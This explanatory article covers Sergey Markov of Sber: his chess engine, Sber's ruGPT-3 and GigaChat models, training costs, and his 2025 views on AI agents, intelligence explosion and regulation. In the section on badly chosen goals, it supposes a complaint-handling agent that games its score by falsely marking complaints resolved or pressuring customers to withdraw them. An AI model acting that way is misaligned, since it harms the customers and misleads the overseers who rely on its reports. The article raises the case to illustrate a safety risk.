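# Sergey Markov's Habr articles, lectures and interviews on machine learning

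## Who Sergey Markov is and where Markov explains AI

Sergey Sergeyevich Markov is a Russian specialist in machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He wrote the chess program SmarThink, founded the popular-science site XX2 ВЕК and directs AI development at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank trades as Sber and builds its own chatbot and image generator. Markov explains AI to Russian-speaking audiences in articles, talks, interviews and a book. English-language sources, especially those about chess, often spell his surname Markoff.

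Markov first worked on computer chess, writing SmarThink, a chess engine (a program that chooses moves), in C++. Its publicity stresses an attacking style. SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, in 2005. At the 2008 Commonwealth championship it came third, behind the engines WildCat and Strelka. Markov was still working on it a decade later, and version 1.98 came out in January 2018.

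On 1 October 2003 Markov proposed a chess programming technique, the "same threat extension", on the Computer Chess Club, a forum for people who write engines. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sergei Markoff* lists it as the Botvinnik-Markoff extension, after Markov and Mikhail Botvinnik, the world champion who spent much of his later life on chess programs. The technique addresses the horizon problem, which arises because an engine can look only so many moves ahead. Suppose an engine is about to lose a rook but can first give a series of pointless checks, each of which forces a reply. The checks can delay the loss until it lies beyond the last move the engine examines, so the engine rates the position as safe. With Markov's extension, the engine works out what the opponent would do if the engine passed its turn. If the same threat is still there after the delaying moves, the engine searches deeper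 along that line before it judges the position.

Markov went on posting to the forum for years. Some posts were practical, such as a notice of a new SmarThink website in April 2017 and a technical query about a rating program in March 2018. Two posts from 6 June 2019 were about history. One concerned Alex Bernstein, the IBM programmer behind one of the first complete chess programs, and the other a little-known "paper machine" for chess, a set of rules that a person carries out by hand. Markov was still drawing on half-forgotten history in 2025, when an interviewer asked him about AI's cycles of boom and disappointment and he listed what researchers had built in the supposedly barren 1970s.

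XX2 ВЕК addresses a wider public than a forum for engine authors. Its name is a pun on "22nd century", combining the Roman numeral XX, the digit 2 and the Russian word for century. Markov's book on AI, *Охота на электроовец* ("The Hunt for Electric Sheep", after Philip K. Dick's novel about androids), is also part of this effort to reach the public, and covers the field as a whole where a post or talk has room for only one model or question.

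His career at Sber is harder to date. An older version of the Chessprogramming wiki entry describes Markov as the owner of Genesis, a software venture focused on data mining. A newer version describes him as the head of a Sberbank workgroup on the bank's AI systems, especially speech technology. *Machine Learning R&D Department*, a page on Sber's website, names him as the department's managing director and lists language processing, computer vision, speech synthesis, augmented reality and generative art among its areas of work. *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems"), published in the Belarusian science journal Наука и инновации in 2025, gives his post as director for the development of AI technologies. Only the journal's description has a firm date, December 2025, and no source gives a start date for any of these jobs. The last two titles may describe the same job.

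The journal's introduction credits Markov with leading research on Sber's chatbot GigaChat, the image generator Kandinsky and the music generator SymFormer. Markov told the journal that the image work began in 2021, when OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Sber responded with ruDALL-E Malevich, which he now calls tiny. Its successor was named after another painter, Kandinsky, and that name became a brand for a family that also covers video and three-dimensional models. GigaChat uses a Kandinsky model when a user asks it for a picture.

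### Habr, a university seminar and a magazine

Habr is a Russian-language site where programmers and companies publish long technical articles that readers can comment on. Many readers write software for a living, so authors can use technical terms and link to code. Companies use their blogs there to teach, but also to show off their engineers and tell potential users what they can try. When an employee signs a post, readers know whom to argue with in the comments, and anyone who has downloaded a model described in the post and found a fault can report it there.

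The most important article here is *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large*, from 2020. In it, Sber announced that anyone could download its Russian counterparts to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. (A language model is a program trained on text to estimate which piece of text is likely to come next.) The article is about two thousand words long in English. It covers topics from the recent history of the field to the choice of training software, and ends by inviting readers to experiment with the models and share the results.

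The English text in circulation is a machine translation without a byline, narrated as "We at Sberbank". It describes a joint project led by a department for experimental machine learning at SberDevices, the company's maker of smart devices, and a language team at Sberbank.AI, while colleagues at SberCloud looked after the supercomputer. It is therefore safest to read the article as Sber's account of its own work. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian*, a 2024 research paper by Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, separately supports Markov's part in that work. It presents thirteen Russian models, including the ruGPT-3 line from the Habr article, and Markov is one of its thirteen authors.

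A lecture gives Markov more time and a narrower audience. On 5 September 2024 he spoke at the main scientific seminar of Innopolis University, in the Russian technology town of Innopolis. *Передовой край исследований в области больших языковых моделей* (Markov, 2024) had a 90-minute slot and covered the frontier of research on large language models. The recording is on the video service VK Video. The only audience figure is 406 views of the seminar's entry on Math-Net.Ru, the mathematics portal of the Steklov Institute in Moscow. That figure counts visits to the entry, not views of the video.

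Zhanna Komarova interviewed Markov for the December 2025 issue of Наука и инновации. Over nine pages, she put about twenty questions and prompts to him, on topics from AI agents and regulation to robots and the value of a degree. The readers need no technical background, so Markov uses comparisons with calculators, hammers and Photoshop. Readers have no comment thread, so any challenge has to come from the interviewer. Komarova did press him at times. When he described a Sber image editor as unique, she replied that such programs seemed to exist already and asked what was new about this one. At other times she asked easier questions, such as when she invited him to name the Sber project that was one hundred percent unique.

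| Date | Format | Title | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2003 | Forum post | *The "same threat extension" as effective way to resolve horizon problem* | Computer Chess Club, as listed by Chessprogramming wiki | A search technique for chess engines |
| 2020 | Company article, no byline in the English translation | *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large* | Habr, for Sber | Training and release of Russian GPT-3 models |
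| 2024 | Co-authored research paper | *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* | ACL Anthology, a library of language-technology papers (Zmitrovich and colleagues) | Thirteen Russian language models |
| 5 September 2024 | Seminar talk, with video | *Передовой край исследований в области больших языковых моделей* (Markov) | Innopolis University | The frontier of research on language models |
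| December 2025 | Magazine interview | *Эпоха разумных систем* | Наука и инновации, no. 12 (274) | AI agents, risks, regulation and Sber's models |

### The employer's interest

Markov works for Sber, which sells the kind of system he explains. Sber was giving its Russian GPT-3 models away in 2020, and by November 2021 it was using them commercially in Salute, its family of voice assistants. *Sber GPT-3* (2021), a report on the trade site Voicebot.ai, carried a statement from Konstantin Kruglov, who ran SberDevices, that networks like ruGPT-3 help to develop "emotional intelligence" in assistants. He wanted users to see the assistant as a partner in conversation rather than a soulless machine.

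Sberbank launched GigaChat in April 2023. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the bank presented it as a rival to ChatGPT that understood Russian better and could make images, which ChatGPT then could not. At first only a small group of testers could use it, through a closed Telegram channel. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a technical paper on the models, came with an open version that anyone could download, while the stronger Lite, Pro and Max models stayed proprietary. Users reach those through a Telegram bot or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to them. Andrey Belevtsev, Sber's head of technology, has since promised corporate clients a model named Ultra that will run on their own premises. In the remark IT Brief New Zealand printed, he emphasized the total cost of ownership.

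In late November 2026 CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reported the launch of Sber's newest model, whose main selling point is that it handles complicated, multi-step tasks, where earlier systems handled only parts of them. A year before, Markov had told his Belarusian interviewer that the field was moving from systems that produce a text or picture in one go towards systems that act over many steps. He was right about the direction, and many people outside Sber expected the same. But because he is a research director at Sber, his account of where AI is heading may also describe what the company is about to launch, and a reader cannot always separate the two.

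Few people who write about language models for the general public have helped build one, as Markov has. He can therefore give readers details that an outside commentator would not know and a marketing department would probably leave out. The Habr article, for example, reports which standard tool for spreading training over many processors did not suit Sber's purposes and what the engineers used instead. Markov can also be frank about limits. In the interview he named scarce computing power as a problem for everyone who trains large models, and said that tighter Western export controls made unequal access to technology especially pressing. He added that Sber does not invent its own programming languages or frameworks, though its engineers rewrite much of the code in the frameworks they use.

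Comparisons between Sber's products and other companies' need more care. Asked which project was wholly unique, Markov named GigaChat, explaining that Sber had trained its language models from scratch on data it had collected and prepared. Every large AI laboratory does the same with its main models, so this does not make GigaChat unique, though it is a fair reason for pride and matters to Russian customers who do not want to depend on a foreign supplier. *GigaChat Family* is similarly loose in claiming that its models are the first foundation and post-trained models designed and trained from scratch for Russian. (Post-training is further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.) Zmitrovich and colleagues, including Markov, had already published thirteen Russian models a year earlier, so "first" seems to hold only if the definition includes post-training.

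The most specific case is Malvina, the image editor that Komarova questioned, which lets users describe changes to a picture in ordinary language. Markov conceded that others build such editors, but claimed that Sber pioneered editing that leaves the rest of the picture unchanged down to the pixel. He said ChatGPT could not be made to edit a photograph without changing the faces in it. He named one competitor, Google's Nano Banana, and mentioned several other interesting projects. He ranked Malvina among the leaders "on a number of metrics" but didn't say which metrics or who had measured them, so readers can't check the claim. His comparison with ChatGPT describes the products of late 2025, and image editors change within months.

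Sber also has a stake in how AI is regulated. In the same interview, Markov attacked the European Union's AI Act as a danger to companies that build language models, and praised Russia's reliance on industry bodies that set their own standards. He may be right about both, and his experience building such models is relevant to the first. But he is a senior employee of Sber, which strict rules would bind, and Komarova did not ask him about that. Her question had itself suggested that hard limits might stifle innovation.

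## How Markov explains language models

Sber's Habr article on its Russian GPT-3 explains language models in the order researchers developed them, from word vectors to attention, the transformer and GPT-3. The article is a team's account, but Markov was close to the work. In 2021, Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* introduced him as chief of the SberDevices department that had helped lead the work. He told the interviewer that largely the same team had made ruGPT-3 and Sber's image generator.

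### Word vectors, attention and the transformer

Sber counts two revolutions in language processing in under ten years, beginning with the word vector. A computer can't do arithmetic on a word, so programmers give each word a list of numbers, its vector. Training adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar lists. "Tea" and "coffee" both follow "a cup of", so their vectors end up close together. The text doesn't need labels, because it already contains each word's surroundings. Word2vec, the tool that made the method popular, came out of work by the researcher Tomáš Mikolov. Its weakness is that a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a lender.

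Attention avoids this by recalculating each word's vector from the words around it. Researchers first added it to recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Over a long text the summary loses early material, so attention gives the network direct access to the individual words.

The Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming, ISP RAS (2025), illustrates attention in its lecture slides with a well-known sentence: "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." A reader knows that "it" means the animal, since streets don't get tired. To make the same connection, a transformer computes three vectors for every token (a word or part of one): a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the token it is processing by the key of each token it can draw on, which gives a relevance score, and turns the scores into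 weights that add up to one:

weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Here q is the query, k a key and d the dimension of those vectors, and the sum runs over all available tokens. The token's new vector is the average of the values, using these weights. Suppose, ignoring the other words, that the scaled score is 2 for "animal" and 0 for "street". Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, "animal" gets about 88% of the weight and "street" 12%. GPT models use only earlier tokens, so "tired", the word that shows what "it" refers to, is not yet available at "it". The useful connection has to form at "tired", where the network can use "it", "animal" and "street" together.

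In 2017 Google researchers showed that attention works without the recurrent network, and called their design the transformer. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, which suits graphics cards. The change was slower than in Sber's account, which presents the transformer as the second revolution and moves almost directly to GPT-3. According to older slides from ISP RAS (2023), the first tests, on translation, brought no substantial jump in quality. In 2018 OpenAI built GPT-1, with 12 layers and about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it on fiction to predict text, then trained it again for each task. With GPT-3, users could often skip that second round of training.

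### One task, many skills

According to Sber, GPT models solve exactly one problem, which is to try to predict the next token from the ones before it. Vladimir Mayorov's lecture *Языковые модели на основе нейронных сетей* (2025) gives the example of the unfinished Russian sentence "Осенью часто идёт…", roughly "In autumn there is often…". Suppose a model gives "rain" a probability of 70%, "snow" 20% and everything else 10%. If the training text continues with "rain", the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it continues with "snow", the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then changes the parameters slightly to give the word that actually came next a higher probability, and repeats this for billions of tokens. To write, the program picks a token from its list of probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

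This leads to Sber's central argument. If a program can continue conversation transcripts, novels and question-and-answer sessions well, it can chat, tell stories and answer questions without separate training for each, because every reply, paragraph or answer continues the text before it. A user may only need to supply a few examples within the model's context, the stretch of text it can take into account, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3. For example, the most likely continuation of "cat – кошка, dog – собака, house –" is "дом", so the model translates the word without having been trained as a translator.

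Sber also quoted a joke by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about "Software 3.0", in which programmers would prepare prompts instead of datasets. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen had taken the joke further by asking whether this was a new way of programming. Programming with prompts has since become an ordinary selling point. According to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), developers using Sber's newest model switch on the tools it needs and describe the task in text, without listing the steps.

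The continuation argument explains why one training task can serve so many uses, but not why the continuations should be any good. People write both "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and training on prediction rewards whatever is typical of the training text. Sber knew that raw continuation was not enough for a product. Its assistant Joy used an earlier model, GPT-2 Medium, which engineers trained on Russian literature and then on dialogues. They added a ranking system to choose the most interesting reply, a set of fixed rules for sensitive questions, and a separate model for dodging provocative ones.

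Test results for ruGPT-3 were also modest. Zmitrovich and colleagues list its scores on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. For models of this type, they apply the continuation argument directly by writing out the text with each possible answer and choosing the answer that makes the whole text most probable. The 760-million-parameter model scored 50.5 overall, against 81.1 for people. On PARus, where the task is to pick the more plausible of two causes or effects, it was right 58.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 98.2%. ruRoBERTa-large, a model less than half its size, reached 68.1 overall after further training on the tasks. That training makes the comparison unfair, and Sber had promised flexibility only from large models that were given examples. The ruGPT-3 scores did rise with size, from 43.8 for the smallest model to 46.8 and then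 50.5.

Later models do far better, partly because developers now train them further after they have learned to predict text. *GigaChat Family* reports that Sber's open base model scores 0.422 on MERA, another Russian benchmark, and that the post-trained version scores 0.512. People score 0.852. The post-training used about 250,000 items, and professional trainers assessed the dialogues for accuracy, safety and how well they followed instructions. A chatbot's helpful manner therefore owes a good deal to people choosing good answers, which the 2020 explanation does not cover.

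Sber did not address whether prediction amounts to understanding. Seminar slides from Moscow State University's nuclear physics institute, SINP MSU (2025), make the usual objection that language models do not think or reason in the human sense, and that their answers only look like the result of logic because they come from predicting the next token. Next-token prediction alone does not establish this. The training task determines how developers score a network, but not which calculations the network uses to score well. A network that correctly continues "48 × 37 =" may have memorized the answer or learned to multiply. Testing it on problems that were not in the training text can help distinguish the two, as can studying its internal calculations. The same slides describe methods that improve a model's reasoning by getting it to write out intermediate steps, which suggests that the steps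 help produce the answer.

Five years after the Habr article, Наука и инновации asked Markov whether language models think, reflect and plan. He replied "in a certain sense" and pointed to their ability to build chains of reasoning. He compared their use of outside tools to the way people normally multiply five-digit numbers on paper or with a calculator, though they could try to do it in their heads. He seems to care more about what a system can work out with its tools than about whether it works the way a brain does.

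### The arithmetic of training

The article includes Sber's estimates of how long training would take on a single V100, a professional Nvidia graphics card. GPT-3 Small, with 125 million parameters, would need about six months, and the largest version, with 175 billion, would need almost 500 years. The largest version has 1,400 times as many parameters and would take about a thousand times as long, as one would expect if processing each token uses every parameter.

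Sber's supercomputer Christofari had 75 nodes of 16 such cards each, or 1,200 in all. If 1,200 cards worked 1,200 times as fast as one, six months (about 4,380 hours) would shrink to 3.7 hours, and 500 years to five months. Sber gave the small model's training time on Christofari as "just a few hours". It estimated that training the largest version at cloud prices would cost more than a billion rubles, even assuming perfect scaling, which it called unattainable in principle.

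Training speed doesn't grow in proportion to the number of cards, because the cards have to coordinate. In the simplest arrangement, each card processes its own share of the text, and then the cards combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step. Suppose a step takes 100 seconds of calculation on one card, and combining the results takes one second regardless of the number of cards. A hundred cards need one second for the calculation and one for the exchange, so they are only 50 times as fast as a single card. A thousand cards need 1.1 seconds in total and are 91 times as fast. Engineers can give each card more text per step, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves the model less.

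The largest models also do not fit in one card's memory. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 holds at most 32. The 500-year run on one card is therefore hypothetical. Engineers have to split the model itself across cards, which then pass intermediate results to each other during every training step. PyTorch's standard tool for distributed training, torch.distributed, did not suit Sber's needs, so the team used Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. DeepSpeed let them train models of more than 1.5 billion parameters without writing a lot of extra code.

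Zmitrovich and colleagues later published training times that can be used to check the estimate. The figures for another model, ruGPT-3 XL, come from its download page, SberDevices' *rugpt3xl*. Multiplying the number of cards by the number of training days gives the total card time.

| Model | Parameters | Cards | Days | Card-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3 Small | 125 million | 32 | 7 | 224 |
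| ruGPT-3 Medium | 355 million | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| ruGPT-3 Large | 760 million | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| ruGPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 256 | about 10 | about 2,560 |

Six months on one card is about 180 card-days, so the estimate for the small model was fairly close to the 224 that the real run took. Large has six times as many parameters as Small but used nine times the card time, and some of the excess probably went on coordinating more cards. XL has 1.7 times Large's parameters but used only 1.25 times its card time. SberDevices saved computing by training it mainly on stretches of 512 tokens and with a less demanding form of attention. These runs had far fewer than 1,200 cards to themselves. Large used about a tenth of that number, while other Sber teams needed Christofari for vision and speech.

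All this reminded Sber's engineers of the mainframe era, when many programmers shared one large computer. They wrote that in the late 1960s an hour on such a machine cost about as much as its operator earned in a month. They compared themselves to Sasha Privalov, the programmer in the Strugatsky brothers' comic novel *Monday Begins on Saturday*, who works with a computer named Aldan at an institute of magic, except that they had Christofari instead of Aldan and deep learning instead of magic. Costs have grown since then, and in Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), experts estimate the cost of developing Sber's newest model at 4–6 billion rubles.

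### What Sber released in 2020

The name "GPT-3 Large" is easy to misread. OpenAI had described eight sizes of GPT-3, and Large, with 760 million parameters, is about 230 times smaller than the famous one. Sber offered three models for download: a Medium, which it rounded to 350 million parameters, and two versions of Large.

All three learned from over 600 gigabytes of text. Sber had gathered Russian literature, the Russian and English Wikipedias, news and question-and-answer sites, public parts of the Russian forum Pikabu, and Omnia Russica, an existing collection of Russian web text. It added program code from GitHub and Stack Overflow to see whether the models could write programs. The ratio of Russian to other languages was about nine to one, whereas OpenAI's mix was 93% English. Zmitrovich and colleagues put the corpus at 450 gigabytes and don't explain the difference. Sber's figure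 was for a first version of the corpus, so later filtering may account for it.

The two Large models differ in their attention. With dense attention, every token draws on all the tokens before it. A full context of 2,048 tokens involves about 2.1 million pairs, and doubling the context roughly quadruples that number. Sparse attention skips most of the pairs, which reduces computation but may miss an important connection. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 alternates the two kinds but had not given the exact sequence, so Sber trained one Large with alternating layers and another with only dense layers. Sber called the dense model the most powerful of the three and planned to use such models to measure how much accuracy faster designs lose. The article has no figures for that loss.

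Sber accompanied the release with a competition for business and social uses of ruGPT-3, including a junior category for generating school-leaving exam essays. It also hoped that outsiders would improve on its work. Markov told Serokell that in October 2021 a GitHub contributor had submitted code that made the models generate up to ten times faster, and that Sber had adopted it for both ruGPT-3 and its image generator.

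### From ruGPT-3 to GigaChat 4

*Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021) reported that the 760-million-parameter model powered Joy and Athena, two of the three characters in Sber's Salute assistants. The next model, ruGPT-3.5, had 13 billion parameters, and PromptLayer's model directory entry *ruGPT-3.5-13B* describes it as the foundation of GigaChat. The open GigaChat model that Sber's team described in 2025 had 20 billion parameters and a context of 131,000 tokens. It used only about 3.3 billion parameters for any one token because of its "mixture of experts" design, in which the network sends each token through a few of its many specialized parts.

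GigaChat 4, which Sber released in November 2026, uses the same idea on a much larger scale. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that the model has 708 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active for each token. That is less than a quarter of the number the original GPT-3 used per token, though the whole model is four times as large. It was to be trained on about 20 trillion tokens of text. It solves 80.89% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it scores 23.91%, compared with 43.42% for the Chinese model DeepSeek 4.1.

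The context has grown 512-fold since 2020, to 1,048,576 tokens. Dense attention would now involve about 262,000 times as many pairs of tokens, so the sparse methods that Sber was testing on a small model have become necessary. According to Antipov, GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects the most significant parts of the earlier text. ITWeb, which carried a press release, instead refers to a proprietary design with "linear attention", a term for methods whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Antipov's account is probably more reliable because it names a specific method.

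Estimates of how far Russia lags in AI differ. Mironenko, in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, quotes a specialist who puts the gap at about a generation and a half. Mironenko blames scarce hardware, emigration and censorship, and says GigaChat's political filter was so strict that it made the bot unusable. He also dates serious Russian interest in language models to the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Sber's work two years earlier, although funding did increase greatly after ChatGPT. In Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), the Sberbank executive Anton Frolov estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and twelve behind the best American ones. He attributed the lag mainly to chips.

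Markov's own explanations are harder to trace over the same years. Math-Net.Ru lists a title but no abstract for his September 2024 talk at Innopolis, so the 2025 interview is the better guide to what changed. By then he was describing models that developers train to insert control commands into their text for other software to carry out. This extends the 2020 argument, since a model's request to a calculator is also a continuation of the text.

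He was more cautious about size. In 2020 Sber had planned larger models and larger datasets. Markov told Наука и инновации that a parameter count means little without the training time and the amount of data, and that the returns from simply adding data and hardware would gradually shrink. He said digitized data was growing more slowly than computing power. Sber's engineers were already reusing their better material. By the figures in *GigaChat Family*, the 2025 model went through its 230 billion tokens of code between five and six times, but through its web text little more than once. Markov suggested remedies that included using text generated by models and putting the training material in a better order, as in a school course. He also mentioned networks that learn to remove noise from damaged data, which would mean giving up next-token prediction as the basic training task.

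He also did not regard the transformer as final. He named the resources it needs for long texts as a limitation. He listed newer recurrent designs, including RWKV and Mamba, that work noticeably better in some cases, though none had shown a radical advantage across a wide range of tasks. He would not predict that recurrent networks would replace transformers within five years, but he thought they well might. In the Habr article, recurrent networks were the component that attention made unnecessary.

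## Markov on AI agents, myths and dangers

The December 2025 interview is also the fullest record of Markov's views on AI agents and the dangers people see in AI. The editors' introduction in Наука и инновации describes AI as an umbrella term for many separate technologies and distinguishes two main branches. Generative AI makes new content, such as texts, images and music. Interactive or "agentic" AI makes decisions by itself, draws up strategies and pursues complex goals, which the editors think makes it indispensable in a fast-changing world.

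Markov himself distinguishes agents more simply, by whether a system produces its result in one go or works through a task in several steps. As it works, an interactive system may use outside tools, exchange information with other programs or go back to the user. Researchers built the first systems of several cooperating agents in the 1970s, so he does not consider agency new, but he says language models gave that work a "second wind". The typical agent is now a language model with some form of long-term memory.

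Markov's definition works better for classifying tasks than products, since the same chatbot can be generative for one request and agentic for another. A chatbot that can search the web and run code is generative when a user asks for a limerick and it answers in one go. If the user asks which of three cities had the wettest autumn, it may search for rainfall records, write a program to add them up, find that a month is missing and search again, which makes it agentic. GigaChat's use of Kandinsky to draw a picture falls somewhere in between. It involves an outside tool, but the user has already decided what to do, and the editors' definition would probably not count it as agentic.

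The number of steps matters because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), compared with 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Agents can do better by checking their work, or worse if an early mistake misleads them later. Prime's *Греф: доверять ИИ сложные задачи преждевременно* (2026) reports that Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in September 2026 that agents had become more accurate over the past year but that it was too early to trust them with complex tasks. Two months later Sberbank launched GigaChat 4, which CNews presented as able to act autonomously and solve complex tasks. A model may be able to do a job that a careful bank would still not leave to it unsupervised, so both statements can be true.

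### Neither a winter nor an explosion

Markov expects AI to keep improving without stalling or getting out of control. When Komarova asked whether the present boom might end in another "AI winter", he said he regarded the idea of winters and springs with some irony. In the 1970s, supposedly a winter, researchers built the first convolutional networks, a design that later transformed image recognition, and the Stanford Research Institute got leading results in speech recognition, dialogue and robot control. Markov thinks a market correction is probably inevitable, but he doubts that progress will stop, because search engines, phone cameras and voice interfaces already use machine learning.

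Markov (2018) had told this history differently seven years earlier. In the lecture *AI for doctors*, he said that the first AI spring ended in the late 1970s, when many hopes collapsed, and that people forgot about the field for a long time. When he was a student, neural networks came up only in an elective course. He also dated convolutional networks to around the turn of the century. The two accounts are compatible if research continued while money and prestige went elsewhere, but the later one makes a winter sound much milder. The wide use of AI also protects existing products better than it protects research budgets, which can shrink while people keep using the results of earlier research.

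The opposite scenario is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves, become better at improving themselves and soon escape human control. Markov calls this "slightly unscientific fiction". Some of his reasons are practical, such as the difficulty of expanding power supplies as fast as developers expand their computing budgets. Others come from physics and mathematics. Bremermann's limit, which he links to the more modern Margolus–Levitin theorem, caps the speed at which a physical system can process information. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Algorithmic complexity is another limit, because some problems require so many steps that faster hardware barely helps. He concludes that a system's intellectual power cannot grow indefinitely.

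This is true, but an explosion doesn't have to be infinite to be dangerous. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov pointed out that the human brain runs on 20 watts, which at that minimum is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common rough estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ signals between neurons a second, millions of times fewer. A 100-megawatt data center also uses as much power as five million brains. His point about the brain's efficiency therefore undermines his argument, because it shows that physics allows abilities far above human ones.

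Markov has a better argument in his expectation that the returns from adding data and hardware will shrink. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let I be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and suppose it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c · Iᵏ

where c is a constant and k measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If k is above 1, growth becomes faster and faster and, on paper, reaches infinity in a finite time. If k equals 1, growth is exponential, and if k is below 1 it is slower than that. Physical limits would eventually stop all three, so the dispute is mainly about k, for which Markov offered no estimate. Shrinking returns from data and hardware would make k smaller, but they don't show that it is below 1.

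### Hostile machines and badly chosen goals

Markov is equally ironic about plots like *The Terminator*'s, in which machines turn on people. He told Komarova that there were objective reasons to expect such predictions to fail, but the reasons he gave concern the intelligence explosion. He also said that people shouldn't take the predictions lightly or just let things take their course.

In his 2018 lecture, Markov followed Alan Turing in defining AI by what it does, which is to automate tasks that people usually solve with their intelligence. This definition doesn't depend on machine consciousness, which he did not discuss in the interview. He distinguished applied AI, which does one specific job, from universal AI, which could do any intellectual task a human can. He classed every system built by then as applied, since a chess program, for example, can't drive a car. By 2025 he was saying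 that models combining vision, language and action had given developers their first view of a path to truly universal robots. He hasn't explicitly withdrawn the old classification, but a language model that translates, writes code and plans a search doesn't fit it well.

In a lecture described in hardproblem.ru's *How Should We Think About Artificial Intelligence Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Anton Kuznetsov argued that there is no theory of consciousness or reliable test that could settle whether AI is conscious. He expects people's concepts of consciousness to change gradually, which he thinks will probably do more to resolve the question than a scientific discovery.

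People who worry about AI safety usually reply to the Terminator comparison that a machine needs neither hatred nor awareness to do harm, only a badly chosen goal and enough capability. Markov's own work includes a harmless example of a badly chosen goal. His team trained a model to estimate people's ages from a week of activity data recorded by a wearable device. Its estimates had a correlation of about 0.82 with calendar age, but they didn't also reflect biological age, which the team had hoped would indicate the risk of death without separate training. Markov attributed this to people's movements following the calendar, since children start school at seven and adults retire at a set age, whatever their health. The researchers noticed that the model had learned what its training rewarded rather than what they wanted, and trained another directly on records of deaths.

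A mistake like this is easier to catch in a program that only outputs a number than in an agent that acts. If a company trains an agent to handle customer complaints and scores it by how many it closes, the agent might learn to mark complaints as resolved without dealing with them, or to pressure customers into withdrawing them. Markov's argument about physical limits does not rule out this kind of failure, because it requires neither consciousness nor an intelligence explosion.

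### Errors that people cannot appeal

Markov thinks the real risks come from the way organizations use software to make decisions about people. He cites, for example, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab, who found that face-analysis systems were less accurate for dark-skinned people and for women. He attributes the disparity to unbalanced training data. If a company built such a system into airport check-in or payment terminals, a large group of people would regularly lose time or be unable to use the service.

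His second example is the British Post Office. Starting in the 1990s, a faulty computer system reported shortfalls at local branches, and the people who worked there had to cover them with their own money. They asked for an audit for years, but the Post Office resisted. Some lost their jobs, some went to prison, and Markov mentions a confirmed suicide. He also gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because someone mistyped the applicant's date of birth. The applicant can't inspect the system, because it is a trade secret. Markov compares the effect to that of a court verdict, except that a defendant can see the evidence, get a lawyer and argue against the other side.

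The Post Office system was accounting software with no machine learning, so the case mainly shows how an organization can trust a computer over its own staff. That fits Markov's view that the risks are partly social. It doesn't establish that the social risks are greater than the risk of losing control of capable agents, and he didn't compare the two.

He had raised a related problem in 2018 when discussing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Critics objected that its recommendations depended heavily on which consultants advised IBM. Doctors using Watson could at least look up the relevant clinical studies and record their disagreement, which a rejected loan applicant usually can't do.

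Markov's remedies include transparent algorithms, checks on data and a system for appealing against automated decisions. He also suggested criteria that would rule out any possibility of error, which no statistical system can meet. Khomyakov, a speaker quoted by the Moscow university HSE, made a similar case about biased hiring systems and about driverless cars that had not been trained on ambulances and overturned vans. He put the accuracy of AI at 95% at most and asked whether people would accept that when lives were at stake. That limit does not apply to every task, but his question still matters at 99%. Appeals are the most practical of Markov's proposals because they address the errors that will still get through.

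### Four ways to regulate AI

Komarova asked whether a single law for AI made sense, when AI was a tool comparable to matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Markov agreed and said a law on matrix multiplication would sound absurd. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because a law can regulate particular uses of a technology. Cars, for example, are regulated without a law on combustion, and Markov himself approved of strict certification for the algorithms that drive vehicles.

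He described four approaches, as they stood in late 2025:

| Approach | Markov's description | Markov's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No single law; standards for particular fields and some state laws | Sensible, since a general AI law would be strange |
| European Union | One comprehensive law, the AI Act, several hundred pages long | Half-baked, and a "shot in the foot" |
| China | Several sets of rules that state aims and principles, with almost no penalties except blocking a service | Designed to avoid harming development |
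| Russia | Similar to the United States, but with a large role for industry bodies that set standards | Potentially quite workable |

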